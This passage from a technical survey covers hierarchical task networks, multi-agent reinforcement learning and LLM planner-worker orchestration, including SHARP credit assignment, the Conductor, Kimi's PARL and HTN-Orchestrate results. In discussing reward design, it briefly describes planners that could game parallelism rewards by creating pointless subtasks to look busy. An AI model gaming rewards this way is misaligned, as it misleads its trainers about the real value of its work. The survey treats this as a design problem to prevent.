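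A fuller task network would give each agent its own tasks and specify how they interact. *A Multi-Agent Extension of a Hierarchical Task Network Planning Formalism* (Cardoso and Bordini, 2017) proposed a notation for this called MA-HTN. Each agent has its own description of what it can do, what it knows and what it has to achieve, so its planner never sees another agent's private details. Each primitive task also has two extra lists, one of other agents' actions that would conflict with it and one of other agents' actions that it depends on.

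The main example has three planetary rovers, which analyze rock, analyze soil and take photographs. Transmitting data to the lander can cause a conflict, because another rover may be using the channel. If a photographic target is visible from the spot where a rover will collect a sample, the rover taking the photograph has to finish first.

In this notation, r1's task "enter the channel" would depend on r2's task "hold the lever". But the list records only the names of the action and the agent, so it would not show that the lever has to be held *while* r1 passes, whereas the photograph has to be taken *before* the sample. The developer also has to mark every conflict and dependency by hand. Cardoso and Bordini demonstrate the notation by automatically translating two running multi-agent programs into it, the second for a mixed team of land and water robots that monitors floods. They do not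 measure how good the resulting plans are, and no agent in their system learns.

### Assigning subtasks to particular agents

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (Zheng and Yu, 2024) combines this kind of assignment with learning. A reward machine is a diagram of states in which events, such as "agent 1 presses button a", trigger moves between states, and some moves bring a reward. The paper's method, MAHRM, has a reward machine for each subtask at each level of a hierarchy.

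In their hardest task, three agents have to get through a door that is open only while two of four buttons are pressed. One solution takes three stages:

1. Agent 1 presses a and agent 2 presses b, so agent 3 can go through.
2. Agent 3 presses c on the far side while agent 1 keeps pressing a, so agent 2 can go through.
3. Agent 2 presses d while agent 3 keeps pressing c, so agent 1 can go through.

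There are four such solutions and six ways to assign three agents to the roles, which makes 24 complete plans. A single machine that covers them all needs 32 states. In MAHRM, the top level chooses one of the 24 plans, the middle level assigns a subtask such as "press a" to each agent, and the bottom level chooses the moves.

MAHRM also discards any assignment that could not advance the machine. With five subtasks and three agents, the first stage of a chosen plan has 5³ = 125 possible assignments, and this rule leaves only one. The middle level therefore has almost nothing to learn. Assigning credit among agents is also simple, because each agent earns a reward of 1 for completing its own subtask, whether or not its teammates complete theirs.

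MAHRM learned the door task, while none of the three rival methods found a workable policy. Two of the rivals used the 32-state machine, so they also had all 24 solutions, but in a form that didn't specify each agent's next step. This is evidence that the hierarchy itself helped, but the tasks are small, and people had already solved the puzzle by hand. Zheng and Yu acknowledge that the machines require a lot of prior knowledge.

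Other jobs need little cooperation once each agent has its own tasks. Prabhakar, Singh and colleagues use a conventional HTN planner for such jobs in *Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (2025). Their system, MaRePReL, first breaks the job into an ordered list of tasks, such as picking up and dropping off each passenger. A second program divides the list among the agents, which then work in parallel. If an agent can't perform its task, the planner makes a new plan during the same episode.

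MaRePReL learns one policy per type of task, so every taxi can use what one taxi learns about picking up a passenger. Hand-written rules remove irrelevant information from each policy's input. When a taxi is on its way to passenger 1, for example, the input includes the locations of that passenger and the other taxi, but not the location of passenger 2.

With two, three or four passengers, MaRePReL learned to complete the deliveries. QMIX and several versions of deep Q-learning almost never succeeded, even after 3 million steps. One of these versions received the agent's plan as an extra input, but that didn't help. This suggests that knowing the plan is not enough without separate policies and simplified inputs, though the test was weak because it compressed the plan into four numbers. When Prabhakar and colleagues continued training the two-passenger policies with four passengers, the system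 needed less than half a million steps to reach the success rate that had taken 3 million from scratch.

MaRePReL would probably fail on FindTreasure. If one task makes another possible, MaRePReL gives both to the same agent, which makes sense for a pickup and a drop-off. In FindTreasure, holding the lever makes passing through the channel possible, so one agent would get both tasks and could not do them at once. Prabhakar and colleagues describe their agents as only loosely coupled and suggest adding "wait" tasks for work that needs several agents together. Their system also requires every agent to see the full state, and the planner's search grows exponentially with the number of agents and task types.

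### How planning problems grow with the team

*HDDLGym* (La, Mon-Williams and Shah, 2025) gives some idea of that growth. It turns HDDL files into environments where several agents can learn. HDDL, the Hierarchical Domain Definition Language, is a standard format for HTN problems that SOMARL also uses. At each step, every agent has a chain of tasks from its overall goal down to one primitive action. To extend these chains, a planner lists the combinations of next tasks for all the agents, removes those in which one agent's action would undo what another agent needs, and uses a learned policy to choose among the rest. Learning therefore determines which method the team uses, whereas in SOMARL it mainly determines how the agents move.

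Before any training, La and colleagues measured how often random choices among the valid combinations solved a problem within 100 steps:

| Problem | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package transport | 100% | 38% | 0% | |
| Satellites | 100% | 78% | 44% | 0% |
| Planetary rovers | 59% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Overcooked | | 80% | 40% | |

The problems generally became larger as agents were added, so the number of agents is not the only cause. In package transport, the number of specific tasks, methods and actions to choose from rose from 184 with one vehicle to 1,570 with two and 11,979 with three. A learner that starts from random choices in the three-vehicle problem would see no successes, the difficulty that led Mu and colleagues to use a planner. Even after a task network rules out invalid plans, far too many valid ones can remain.

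Adding a method can help or hurt. La and colleagues wrote one that lets two vehicles at neighboring locations pass a package between them. With two identical vehicles, it raised the success rate of random choices from 38% to 46% and shortened the average plan from 41 steps to 35, but planning took more than three times as long. With two vehicles of different abilities, the average plan shortened from 26 steps to 18, but only 1% or 2% of attempts succeeded, so these averages may rest on very few runs.

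HDDLGym assumes that every action has a predictable effect. Its standard policy works only for a fixed set of agents and objects, so a team that gains a vehicle has to train a new policy.

### Who writes the network

People wrote the tree in SOMARL, the reward machines in MAHRM and the input rules in MaRePReL, and all three groups would like to automate that work. Zhuo and colleagues describe SORL-HTN, an extension of SORL that also learns the methods from records of what the agent did, but their learning curves are for SORL and involve only one agent. A language model can also do the planning. *L2M2* (Geng, 2025) reports that a learning team with a language model as its planner needed less than 20% of the training samples other methods used, and that it remained effective in a second environment when nobody supplied subgoals. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the agents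 that carry out the tasks are also language models, and the system rebuilds its task network when the current one can't solve the problem.

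## Training a planner model and its worker models together

Language models can also fill the manager and worker roles. A planner model receives a question, writes a subtask such as "find what share of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931", and sends it to a worker model. The worker searches the web, reads several pages and returns a short report. The planner then delegates another subtask or answers the question. Many such teams run on written instructions alone, but researchers have begun to train them with reinforcement learning, which again requires deciding whether to credit the planner or a worker for the reward.

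### What a delegated subtask shares with an option

For the planner, delegating a subtask is a single decision that takes a variable number of steps, as in a semi-Markov decision process. The subtask also has the three parts of an option. It can start once the planner has the information needed for the instruction, its policy is the worker's behavior given that instruction, and it ends when the worker reports back or reaches a limit. The planner usually receives the report but not the searches that produced it, so the report resembles a macro-observation.

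A warehouse robot picks from a short list of macro-actions, and a learner can estimate a value for each. A language-model planner can write any sentence, so there is no list to take a maximum over and the semi-Markov backup no longer applies directly. The systems below instead compare whole attempts at the same question, mostly with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which standardizes rewards without a critic, as described earlier. Language-model workers can also follow free-text instructions before training starts, whereas HiMPo's workers had to learn to respond to their goals. This should reduce the instability between layers.

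The size of the team can also change partway through a task, because the planner can create workers as it goes. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, extends the Dec-POMDP so that creating or removing an agent is an action. Zhang notes that work on options usually assumes the options are defined in advance.

A planner can also start several subtasks at once as a joint macro-action. Under the "all" rule, it waits for every report before moving on, so one slow worker delays the whole team. Deng and colleagues' task-network system collects reports as they arrive, which is closer to the "continue" rule.

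Two-level credit assignment for language models began with a single agent. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) names ArCHer, from early 2024, as the pioneer of hierarchical reinforcement learning over many turns. The two levels are the turn (one complete response) and the tokens (word fragments) that make it up. The learner has to work out which turns contributed to the result, then which tokens within them. In a team, it also has to work out which agents contributed.

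### The Shapley value for a planner and two workers

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory and divides a group's result among its members. It considers every order in which the members could join the group, records how much the result improves when each one joins, and averages over the orders:

φ(m) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of members, v(S) is the result group S achieves, and the sum runs over every group S that excludes m. The factorial factor is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before m.

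Suppose a planner P can create two workers, A and B. In this invented example, P alone answers a question correctly 30% of the time, P and A together 60%, P and B together 42%, and all three 90%. Workers without a planner have no subtasks, so they score 0.

| Order of joining | Planner adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, A, B | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| P, B, A | 30 | 48 | 12 |
| A, P, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
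| B, P, A | 42 | 48 | 0 |
| A, B, P | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, P | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 57 | 21 | 12 |

The three values add up to 90, the full team's result. The planner gets the largest share because the workers achieve nothing without it.

Testing every possible team is difficult because the number of teams doubles with each added worker. If the planner is always present, two workers make four teams, and ten make 1,024.

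### How SHARP estimates credit

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP (Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy), which trains the planner and the workers together. A single model plays both roles under different instructions. As the planner it can only delegate, and as a worker it can run Python code or search the web.

Instead of testing every possible team, SHARP removes one worker at a time from a finished attempt:

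credit(m) = R(attempt) − R(attempt without m)

R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a worker's credit is 1, 0 or −1. To remove a worker, SHARP masks its contribution and keeps everything else the same. The planner's credit is the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, multiplied by a constant λ.

In the example above, A's average credit would be 90 − 42 = 48 and B's would be 90 − 60 = 30. With λ = 1, the planner would get about 39. SHARP ranks the two workers correctly, but it uses only one of the terms in the Shapley formula, so the three credits add up to 117 instead of 90.

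The estimate is worse when workers duplicate each other. Suppose workers A and B find the same missing fact, so the team succeeds 90% of the time with either or both. The Shapley value is 10 percentage points for each worker and 70 for the planner, while SHARP's average credit is zero for all three. A worker that checks another worker's result therefore gets credit only if the check changes the answer.

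Chains of subtasks could cause a similar error. Suppose A finds out who wrote a book, and the planner then asks B where that author was born. If SHARP masks A's report but not B's instruction and report, the author's name remains and the planner can still answer. A would get no credit, although B could not have started without A's report.

Chance also affects a worker's credit. Suppose the planner answers correctly half the time with or without a certain worker's report, and the two runs are independent. That useless worker gets a credit of 1 in a quarter of cases and −1 in another quarter. Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure this kind of noise.

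### Combining three rewards

SHARP adds the credit to two other signals. Each agent's reward is

0.9 × team result + 0.9 × credit + 0.1 × tool score

where the team result is R and the tool score is the average validity of the agent's tool calls. The first three rows below come from one successful attempt and the last from a failed one, with λ = 1 and invented outcomes.

| Agent | Team result | Credit | Tool score | Reward |
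|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker whose report the answer needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Worker whose report changed nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Planner of those two workers | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Worker whose report led to a wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.8 |

SHARP attempts each question eight times and standardizes each agent's rewards across the eight attempts. If all eight succeed, the identical team results provide no training signal, but each worker's credit still reflects whether it mattered. In a failed attempt, credit can only be 0 or −1, so a worker that did its job well gets the same credit as one that did nothing.

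The standardization also assumes that "worker 2" is comparable across attempts. But the planner writes new subtasks each time, so worker 2 may check a date in one attempt and look for a name in another.

### What SHARP's training achieved

The main experiments use Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 5,975 MuSiQue questions, which require combining several facts, and tested it on 200 others. They also tested it on three benchmarks it wasn't trained on.

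| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO: planner and workers trained on the team result | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

SHARP scored highest on all four benchmarks, but its lead over MATPO ranged from 3.76 points on MuSiQue to 0.19 on FRAMES. The headline improvement of 14.05% over multi-agent methods compares SHARP with the average of four baselines, one of them untrained. The improvement over MATPO, the strongest of the four, is 5.7%.

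An ablation on MuSiQue shows which role's credit mattered:

| Who gets credit | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.00 | |
| Planner only | 47.60 | 0.60 |
| Workers only | 48.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 50.76 | 3.76 |

All four figures are for Qwen3-8B on the 200 test questions. The baseline of 47.00 comes from a trained team. It is MATPO's score and also the accuracy that *Who Deserves the Reward?* gives for SHARP with the worker-credit computation switched off. The gains therefore measure what worker credit adds to training on the team result. The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the tool score.

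The separate gains add up to 1.60, less than half the joint gain. The difference is too large to be explained by the improvements multiplying, as they would if success requires both a good plan and good execution. Multiplying them gives 47.00 × (47.60/47.00) × (48.00/47.00) = 48.61, a gain of only 1.61.

The planner's credit depends on the workers' credit. If the workers' reports rarely decide the answer, the planner's credit is nearly always zero, and the planner learns little from it. Rewarding workers for reports that decide the answer makes the planner's credit nonzero more often. The planner and workers also share one set of weights, so what the model learns as a worker can change how it plans.

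Chance could also explain why the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. Each of the 200 questions is worth half a point, so the separate gains amount to about one and two questions. If the model answers each question once, the standard error of a 47% score is about 3.5 points, nearly as large as the joint gain. Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than this suggests, but probably not enough to rule out chance.

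The excess is smaller on GAIA-text, where the separate gains were 0.65 for the planner and 0.88 for the workers. SHARP's lead over MATPO there was 2.05, about half a point more than their sum. Giving credit to both roles seems best, but the two results don't show how much of the benefit comes from combining them.

Computing credit for every worker raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds. After training, the team used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. The share of workers with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. More than 80% of workers still made no difference to whether the answer was correct. *Who Deserves the Reward?* suggests that many of these worker calls may be redundant, but SHARP may undervalue some workers whose work overlapped with another's or came early in a chain.

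Mistakes in the answer key also cause mistakes in credit. In one case study, the question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not yet exist. Without this report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The case study classifies the worker as harmful, presumably because the key expects that answer, although the worker's report was more accurate. Training on this credit would teach the worker to be less accurate.

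### Which parts of a run can carry credit

SHARP assigns credit to workers, but a run contains many other things that could earn it. In the earlier of the two surveys, Zhang represents a run as an orchestration trace, a graph of events that includes creating a worker, sending a message, calling a tool, returning a report and combining results. Zhang lists eight units that can carry credit or another training signal, from largest to smallest:

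1. the team
2. a decision by the orchestrator (the planner)
3. a role, such as planner or critic
4. an agent
5. a turn
6. a message
7. a tool call
8. a token

Zhang collected 84 works up to May 4, 2026, and recorded the finest unit each addresses. The most common was the agent (23 works), followed by the role (10), the orchestrator (8), the turn (5) and the message (2). The other 36 had no applicable unit. Only one of the two message-level works, C3, estimates what would have happened if a message had been different. Most of the eight orchestrator-level works don't train individual orchestrator decisions, and Zhang finds the clearest examples in Puppeteer, WideSeek-R1 and Kimi's parallel subagents.

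Zhang selected and labeled these works by hand and warns that the counts don't measure the whole field. The gap still matters because a single message can determine whether a long run succeeds. A critic's timely warning that a plan won't work may save a run of 1,500 steps, but if credit were shared equally among the steps, that warning would get no more than a routine message.

Assigning credit for orchestrator decisions is hard partly because it requires estimating what would have happened under a different decision. Judging whether a worker was worth creating, for example, requires an estimate of how the run would have gone from the same point without it. SHARP approximates this for workers the planner created, but it has nothing to mask when the planner fails to create a worker it needed. Zhang found no method that assigns credit for the decision not to create a worker. Standard Shapley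 values don't cover this case either, since they assume a fixed set of members.

Adding more kinds of credit could count the same success twice, for example if one method credits a useful message and another credits the planner for the delegation that produced it. Zhang found no method that divides the team's reward exactly among the different units.

### Writing the whole plan before anyone starts

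Some systems train only the planner and leave the workers unchanged. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained the Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters, to direct much larger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each question, the Conductor writes three lists of equal length, which give the worker for each step, its subtask, and the earlier results it may read. For a programming problem, it might ask one model for an algorithm and then ask another to read that algorithm and implement it.

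The reward is 0 if a program can't read the lists, 0.5 if the final answer is wrong and 1 if it is right. Because rewards are standardized within each group of attempts, the 0.5 affects the advantages only when some attempts in the group have unreadable lists. If four readable attempts earn 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, their advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same as for rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Conductor gets no separate reward for the quality of a subtask or the choice of a worker.

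The Conductor never answers a question itself, so it cannot fail to delegate. Nothing in the reward discourages needless delegation, but a plan can have at most five steps. The trained Conductor used about three on average, typically one or two for general-knowledge questions and three or four for hard programming problems. Extra steps apparently did not improve its answers enough for training to favor them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Conductor scored 87.5%, compared with 84.8% for its best worker.

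In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) also train a planner to design the whole team in a single decision, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They argue that this avoids having to spread credit over a long sequence of choices. To prevent needless delegation, they let the user limit the number of workers. At the low setting, the planner may do the task itself or create one worker, and at the high setting it may create any number.

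At the low setting, on mathematics problems, the planner learned within 20 training steps to hand over the entire task every time, mostly to the strongest kinds of worker. At the high setting, on web research, it typically ran three or four searches in parallel and added a worker to combine the results. It scored 11.00% on the web research benchmark BrowseComp+, compared with 8.56% for its best single worker. GPT-5 scored 0.50% when Ke and colleagues used it as an untrained planner for the same workers, so a strong model does not necessarily delegate well.

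They also found evidence that some planners failed to delegate. Planners trained from reasoning models, which have learned to work through problems at length, tended to solve the problem first and then pass it to one simple worker, even if the worker was better at solving it. Planners trained from instruction-following models usually created three workers and achieved higher accuracy.

Ke and colleagues built a set of synthetic tasks to test when a team outperforms a single worker. With weak workers, teams did better except on long chains of dependent steps. With stronger workers, teams kept their advantage only on problems that contained misleading notes. A single worker usually relied on the notes, while a team could assign one member to check for contradictions. Some of the teams' advantage may come from training, since only the planners had extra training.

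A planner that writes its whole plan in advance can't adjust it to what the workers find. The recursive version of the Conductor partly solves this because, after seeing a result, it can write another plan or return the answer, up to a maximum number of rounds. Zhang found no work that explicitly trains the decision to stop, but the recursive Conductor comes close, since its reward for the final answer also trains the choice between continuing and stopping. *E³-Orch* (2026) divides the work into milestones and plans each one using the results so far. The milestones also provide intermediate points for assigning credit during training.

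### Rewarding parallel work without rewarding busywork

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, can create up to 100 subagents, and its successor K2.6 can create up to 300. Moonshot trained the planner with a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL) and kept the subagents frozen. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, freezing the subagents makes credit assignment clear, because only the planner's decisions are changing. However, unlike SHARP's workers, the subagents can't learn to handle the planner's instructions better.

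Moonshot describes two ways a planner can go wrong. In serial collapse, it gives everything to one subagent. In fake parallelism, it creates many pointless subtasks to look busy. The reward addresses both:

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first term rewards the quality of the result, the second rewards real parallel work, and the third rewards subagents for finishing their subtasks. λ₁ and λ₂ are reduced to zero during training. Early on, they make the planner try parallel work it might otherwise never discover. If they stayed above zero, the planner could keep earning reward for parallel work that did not improve the answer.

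To check whether parallel work saves time, Moonshot counts critical steps, the sum of the slowest subagent's steps in each stage. If three subagents take 8, 5 and 6 steps in the first stage, and two take 4 and 3 in the second, the total is 26 steps but the critical steps are 8 + 4 = 12. Adding a pointless two-step subtask to the first stage raises the total to 28 but leaves the critical steps at 12, so the planner gains nothing by this measure. Splitting the eight-step job in half would reduce the critical steps to 10, because the slowest job in the first stage would then take six steps.

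Moonshot reports that its subagents reduce critical steps by a factor of 3 to 4.5 in large searches. Zhang points out that the company has left out details others would need to reproduce the training, including how quickly λ₁ and λ₂ fall.

*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) uses a cruder reward, which adds together terms for a correct answer, valid formatting, varied and parallel calls, and efficiency. The parallelism term depends on whether the number of calls in a round reaches a threshold. A planner could reach it with pointless subtasks, so the efficiency term has to discourage them.

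Running many subagents at once does not necessarily save much time. *SwarmBench* (2026) measures the average number of subagents running at the same time and the speedup over running all the work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 had the highest average, but its speedup was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents. *SwarmBench* attributes time savings to avoiding unnecessary waiting and repeated work, which a count of active subagents doesn't measure.

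## A task network that directs language-model agents

A planner model that writes subtasks as it goes can easily lose track of which subtasks depend on the results of others. HTN-Orchestrate, which Deng and colleagues released in October 2026, stores these dependencies in a hierarchical task network outside the model's text. A language model called the Planner builds the network, and other instances of the same model carry out the subtasks and combine the results.

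Deng and colleagues trained no part of the system. They gave an existing open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, different written instructions for each role. The system uses no rewards, and work on one question doesn't change how it handles the next. This distinguishes it from the trained planners above and from SOMARL, whose agents learned to carry out a network that a person had written.

### Two kinds of link and a rule for starting work

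The root of the network is the user's question. A parent-child link means the child is part of the parent's work, and a task's children must together cover the whole task. A prerequisite link joins two children of the same parent and means that one needs the other's result.

A task is ready when

- it has no children,
- nobody has started it, and
- all its prerequisites have completed.

The Planner either breaks a ready task into at most four child tasks or marks it for execution. The system checks that the proposed child tasks cover the original task and that the prerequisites contain no cycles. If either check fails, the Planner has to revise the proposal.

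The system labels a completed task resolved if the evidence supports a full answer, and open if something decisive is missing. Both count as completed under the readiness rule. If a search fails to find a book's publisher, the task that needed the publisher still starts, using whatever else the search found. This prevents one unanswerable subtask from blocking every task that depends on it.

Prerequisite links join only siblings, so they can be coarser than the real dependencies. Suppose task A has children A1 and A2, and A's sibling B needs only the result of A1. The network can only record that B needs A, so B also has to wait for A2.

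### Breaking a task down after its inputs arrive

With late decomposition, the Planner can create a task that depends on another and leave the details for later. Once the task's prerequisites have completed, it returns to the Planner, which uses their results to break it down.

For example, one question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 web research questions with short, hard-to-find answers, asks for the year a radio station first broadcast. The clues lead from a 1993 role-playing game supplement to one of its authors, then to a children's book that this author published in 2015, and then to the author's father, who had a radio program.

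1. The first task was to identify the supplement. The workers found *Creative Campaigning* and its four authors, Tony Pryor, Tony Herring, Jonathan Tweet and Norm Ritchie.
2. With these names, the Planner created a task to check which of the four had written a children's book in 2015. It was Jonathan Tweet, who wrote *Grandmother Fish*.
3. Tweet's father was Roald Tweet, whose program led to the station WVIK and the answer, 1980.

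Deng and colleagues also ran a version that plans the whole network before any research starts. Because its Planner did not yet have the authors' names, it had to write a broader task, a search for children's-book authors with role-playing-game credits, and another task to compare the two lists. This version also answered 1980, but it executed five tasks with 20 workers, compared with four tasks and 15 workers for late decomposition.

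The narrower search works only if the first result is right. If the first task had identified the wrong supplement, the late plan would have led to checks on four irrelevant people, while the broad search might still have found Tweet. Planning everything first can therefore provide a cross-check that late decomposition lacks.

### Local orchestrators and upward synthesis

Each task that the Planner marks for execution is a leaf of the network and gets its own Orchestrator, which can assign workers, wait for reports or finish. Some workers do research and others verify a proposed answer. An Orchestrator can have three workers active at once and make up to twelve decisions. Under its instructions, it should have a verifier confirm an answer before finishing, unless no promising line of research remains.

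In another BrowseComp question, the system had to identify a conductor from a 2008 concert review, an opening piece based on a poem, and a venue dedicated in the early 1990s. The Orchestrator sent out three researchers, one starting from the reviews, one from the venue and one from the opening piece. The researcher who started from the venue found a hall dedicated in 1992, which led to the conductor Linus Lerner. The Orchestrator then assigned a verifier to check the evidence. A version with only one researcher per leaf executed nine leaves and named the wrong conductor.

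This hierarchy has three time scales. A worker chooses an action at every turn, an Orchestrator's assignment lasts until the worker reports, and a leaf lasts until its Orchestrator finishes. An Orchestrator can respond to each report as it arrives, but the Planner starts all ready leaves together and plans again only after they have all finished, which resembles the "all" rule. If one leaf takes ten minutes and another takes an hour, a task that needs only the first result waits an extra 50 minutes.

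When all of a task's children are complete, a model combines their results into a result for the parent. This repeats up the network until the root has an answer. Every child must return something, so the children are joined by "and". A classical task network also has "or", because a compound task can have several methods and any one of them can accomplish it. HTN-Orchestrate's Planner writes only one decomposition per task, so the network contains no alternative if that decomposition is poor.

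### Rebuilding a network that isn't working

The Planner can instead build a new network from the original question if execution fails or the findings leave no plausible answer. It can do this at most once per question.

Before the rebuild, a model extracts supported facts from the reports, each with a quotation and a source. It also records what remains unknown and why the last attempt stopped. The Planner uses this as background, but no task in the new network counts as already done. The Planner is also instructed to keep open a line of research that could find a different candidate.

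One question required the system to name the third song in a list of 24 on a music blog, dated December 27. The first network failed to find the post before a leaf ran out of time. The system kept the candidate albums and the posts it had ruled out, then built a new network with an additional search based on the blog's weekly features. It found the list and correctly answered "Serial Killer" by Tobin Sprout. A version that could not rebuild its network answered "Silent Night". Rebuilding took more workers, with 72 for the full system and 18 for the other version.

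### Results with the same base model

Deng and colleagues compared HTN-Orchestrate with three other ways of running the same model. ReAct is a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. DeepSeek Harness is also a single agent, with a persistent command line and a file editor. In Agent Team, a lead agent divides the task among parallel subagents and combines their reports.

| Benchmark | Questions | ReAct | DeepSeek Harness | Agent Team | HTN-Orchestrate |
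|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | 73.93 | 80.33 | 87.28 | 89.73 |
| FrontierScience-Research | 60 | 25.00 | 31.67 | 40.00 | 43.33 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 100 | 74.00 | 76.00 | 75.00 | 79.00 |
| SUPERChem | 256 | 65.23 | 66.80 | 68.75 | 73.44 |
| PRL-Bench | 100 | 36.13 | 39.89 | 35.81 | 46.00 |

The scores are percentages of questions answered successfully, except for PRL-Bench, which gives the average percentage of grading criteria met on research-level physics problems.

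HTN-Orchestrate scored highest on all five benchmarks. On BrowseComp, most of its advantage over ReAct comes from using a team, since Agent Team already beats ReAct by 13.35 points. HTN-Orchestrate adds another 2.45 points, or 31 questions, which is nearly twice the standard error if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. On FrontierScience-Research, it leads Agent Team by only two questions.

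The results differed on PRL-Bench, where Agent Team did slightly worse than a single agent and HTN-Orchestrate led Agent Team by more than ten points. The workers had no web access on this benchmark and could only reason and run Python code. Deng and colleagues ran their ablations only on BrowseComp, so it is unclear which part of the system helped on the physics problems.

Agent Team also has a kind of plan. According to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), the latest version of the system has a shared task board that lists each task's dependencies and whether it is open, in progress, resolved or cancelled. In this description, a finished result can unlock a dependent task immediately, without waiting for a batch. Deng and colleagues nevertheless classify Agent Team as having no explicit task hierarchy or dependency graph. Apodex also trained its own model to coordinate in this way, whereas the comparison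 ran Agent Team on DeepSeek's model. The results therefore show which design works better with a model trained for neither, but not which complete system is better.

HTN-Orchestrate's lead does not seem to depend on taking longer. In a random sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, it and Agent Team both answered 165 correctly. HTN-Orchestrate was faster on 112 of these, and its median completion time was about 30% shorter. It kept an average of 2.42 workers active at once, compared with 1.82 for Agent Team.

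### How much each part contributes

On the same 200 questions, Deng and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | Accuracy | Correct answers | Right where the full system was wrong | Wrong where the full system was right | Workers per question | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.0% | 184 | | | 23.2 | 25.2 |
| Whole plan written first | 90.5% | 181 | 5 | 8 | 24.8 | 30.0 |
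| One researcher per leaf | 89.5% | 179 | 7 | 12 | 6.1 | 17.7 |
| No rebuilding | 89.5% | 179 | 4 | 9 | 19.0 | 28.2 |

The gaps are only three to five questions, and each version answered each question once. Even the most lopsided comparison, 9 questions against 4, could easily be chance. A fair coin flipped 13 times gives a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. All three changes lowered accuracy, which is weak evidence that each part helps, but the experiment doesn't show which part helps most.

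The evidence that late decomposition saves work is somewhat better. When the Planner wrote the whole plan first, the median number of workers rose from 14 to 16, and the system rebuilt its network on 22.5% of questions instead of 17.5%. But the Planner broke down a task after its prerequisites had finished on only 57 of the 200 questions, so late decomposition could not have helped on most of them.

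The version with one researcher per leaf got five fewer answers right, but it used about a quarter of the workers and half the average time. Without local teams, the Planner had to rebuild the network more often, on 64 questions instead of 35.

The full system rebuilt its network on 35 questions and answered 27 of them correctly. However, the version without rebuilding answered only five fewer questions correctly overall, so it probably got most of those 27 right too. That version can still answer from incomplete evidence when its only network fails.

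The networks were small. Deng and colleagues allowed at most two levels below the root, but the networks had an average depth of about 1.2 and about four leaves, so most questions had a single layer of subtasks. The experiments provide little evidence about long projects that need many levels, which Deng and colleagues leave to future work.

The networks behind correct and incorrect answers were almost the same size, but the incorrect answers took much more work. The 16 incorrect answers used an average of 47.5 workers, compared with 21.0 for the correct ones. The system rebuilt half of the networks behind incorrect answers and 14.7% of those behind correct ones. Harder questions probably cause both the extra work and the errors. Heavy worker use could serve as a warning that an answer needs checking.

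### Labels instead of credit

HTN-Orchestrate has only its labels and one rebuild in place of credit assignment. The labels show the Planner which parts of the question are still unanswered, and the rebuild lets it try again with better information. Both work on questions whose answers nobody knows, whereas SHARP can assign credit only when the correct answer is known.

But an open label marks where the evidence ran out, which may not be where the mistake happened. Suppose the first task in the radio-station question had returned the wrong supplement and labeled its result resolved. The second task would have found that none of the four authors wrote a children's book in 2015 and would have ended up open, although the mistake was in the first. A rebuild might not correct the mistake, since a genuine quotation about the wrong supplement could pass as a supported fact.

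Finding the source of an error is a separate research problem called failure attribution. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the point where a failure becomes visible from the decisive agent and step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. This definition fits poorly with a system that can rebuild its plan, because an early mistake doesn't count as decisive while a new network could still correct it. The first paper's distinction assumes that one agent acts at a time, but HTN-Orchestrate's workers act in parallel.

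Even a perfect diagnosis would help only with the current question, because the Planner's model stays the same. If the model tends to break down a certain kind of question badly, it will do so again.

### Methods written in advance, and methods that models write

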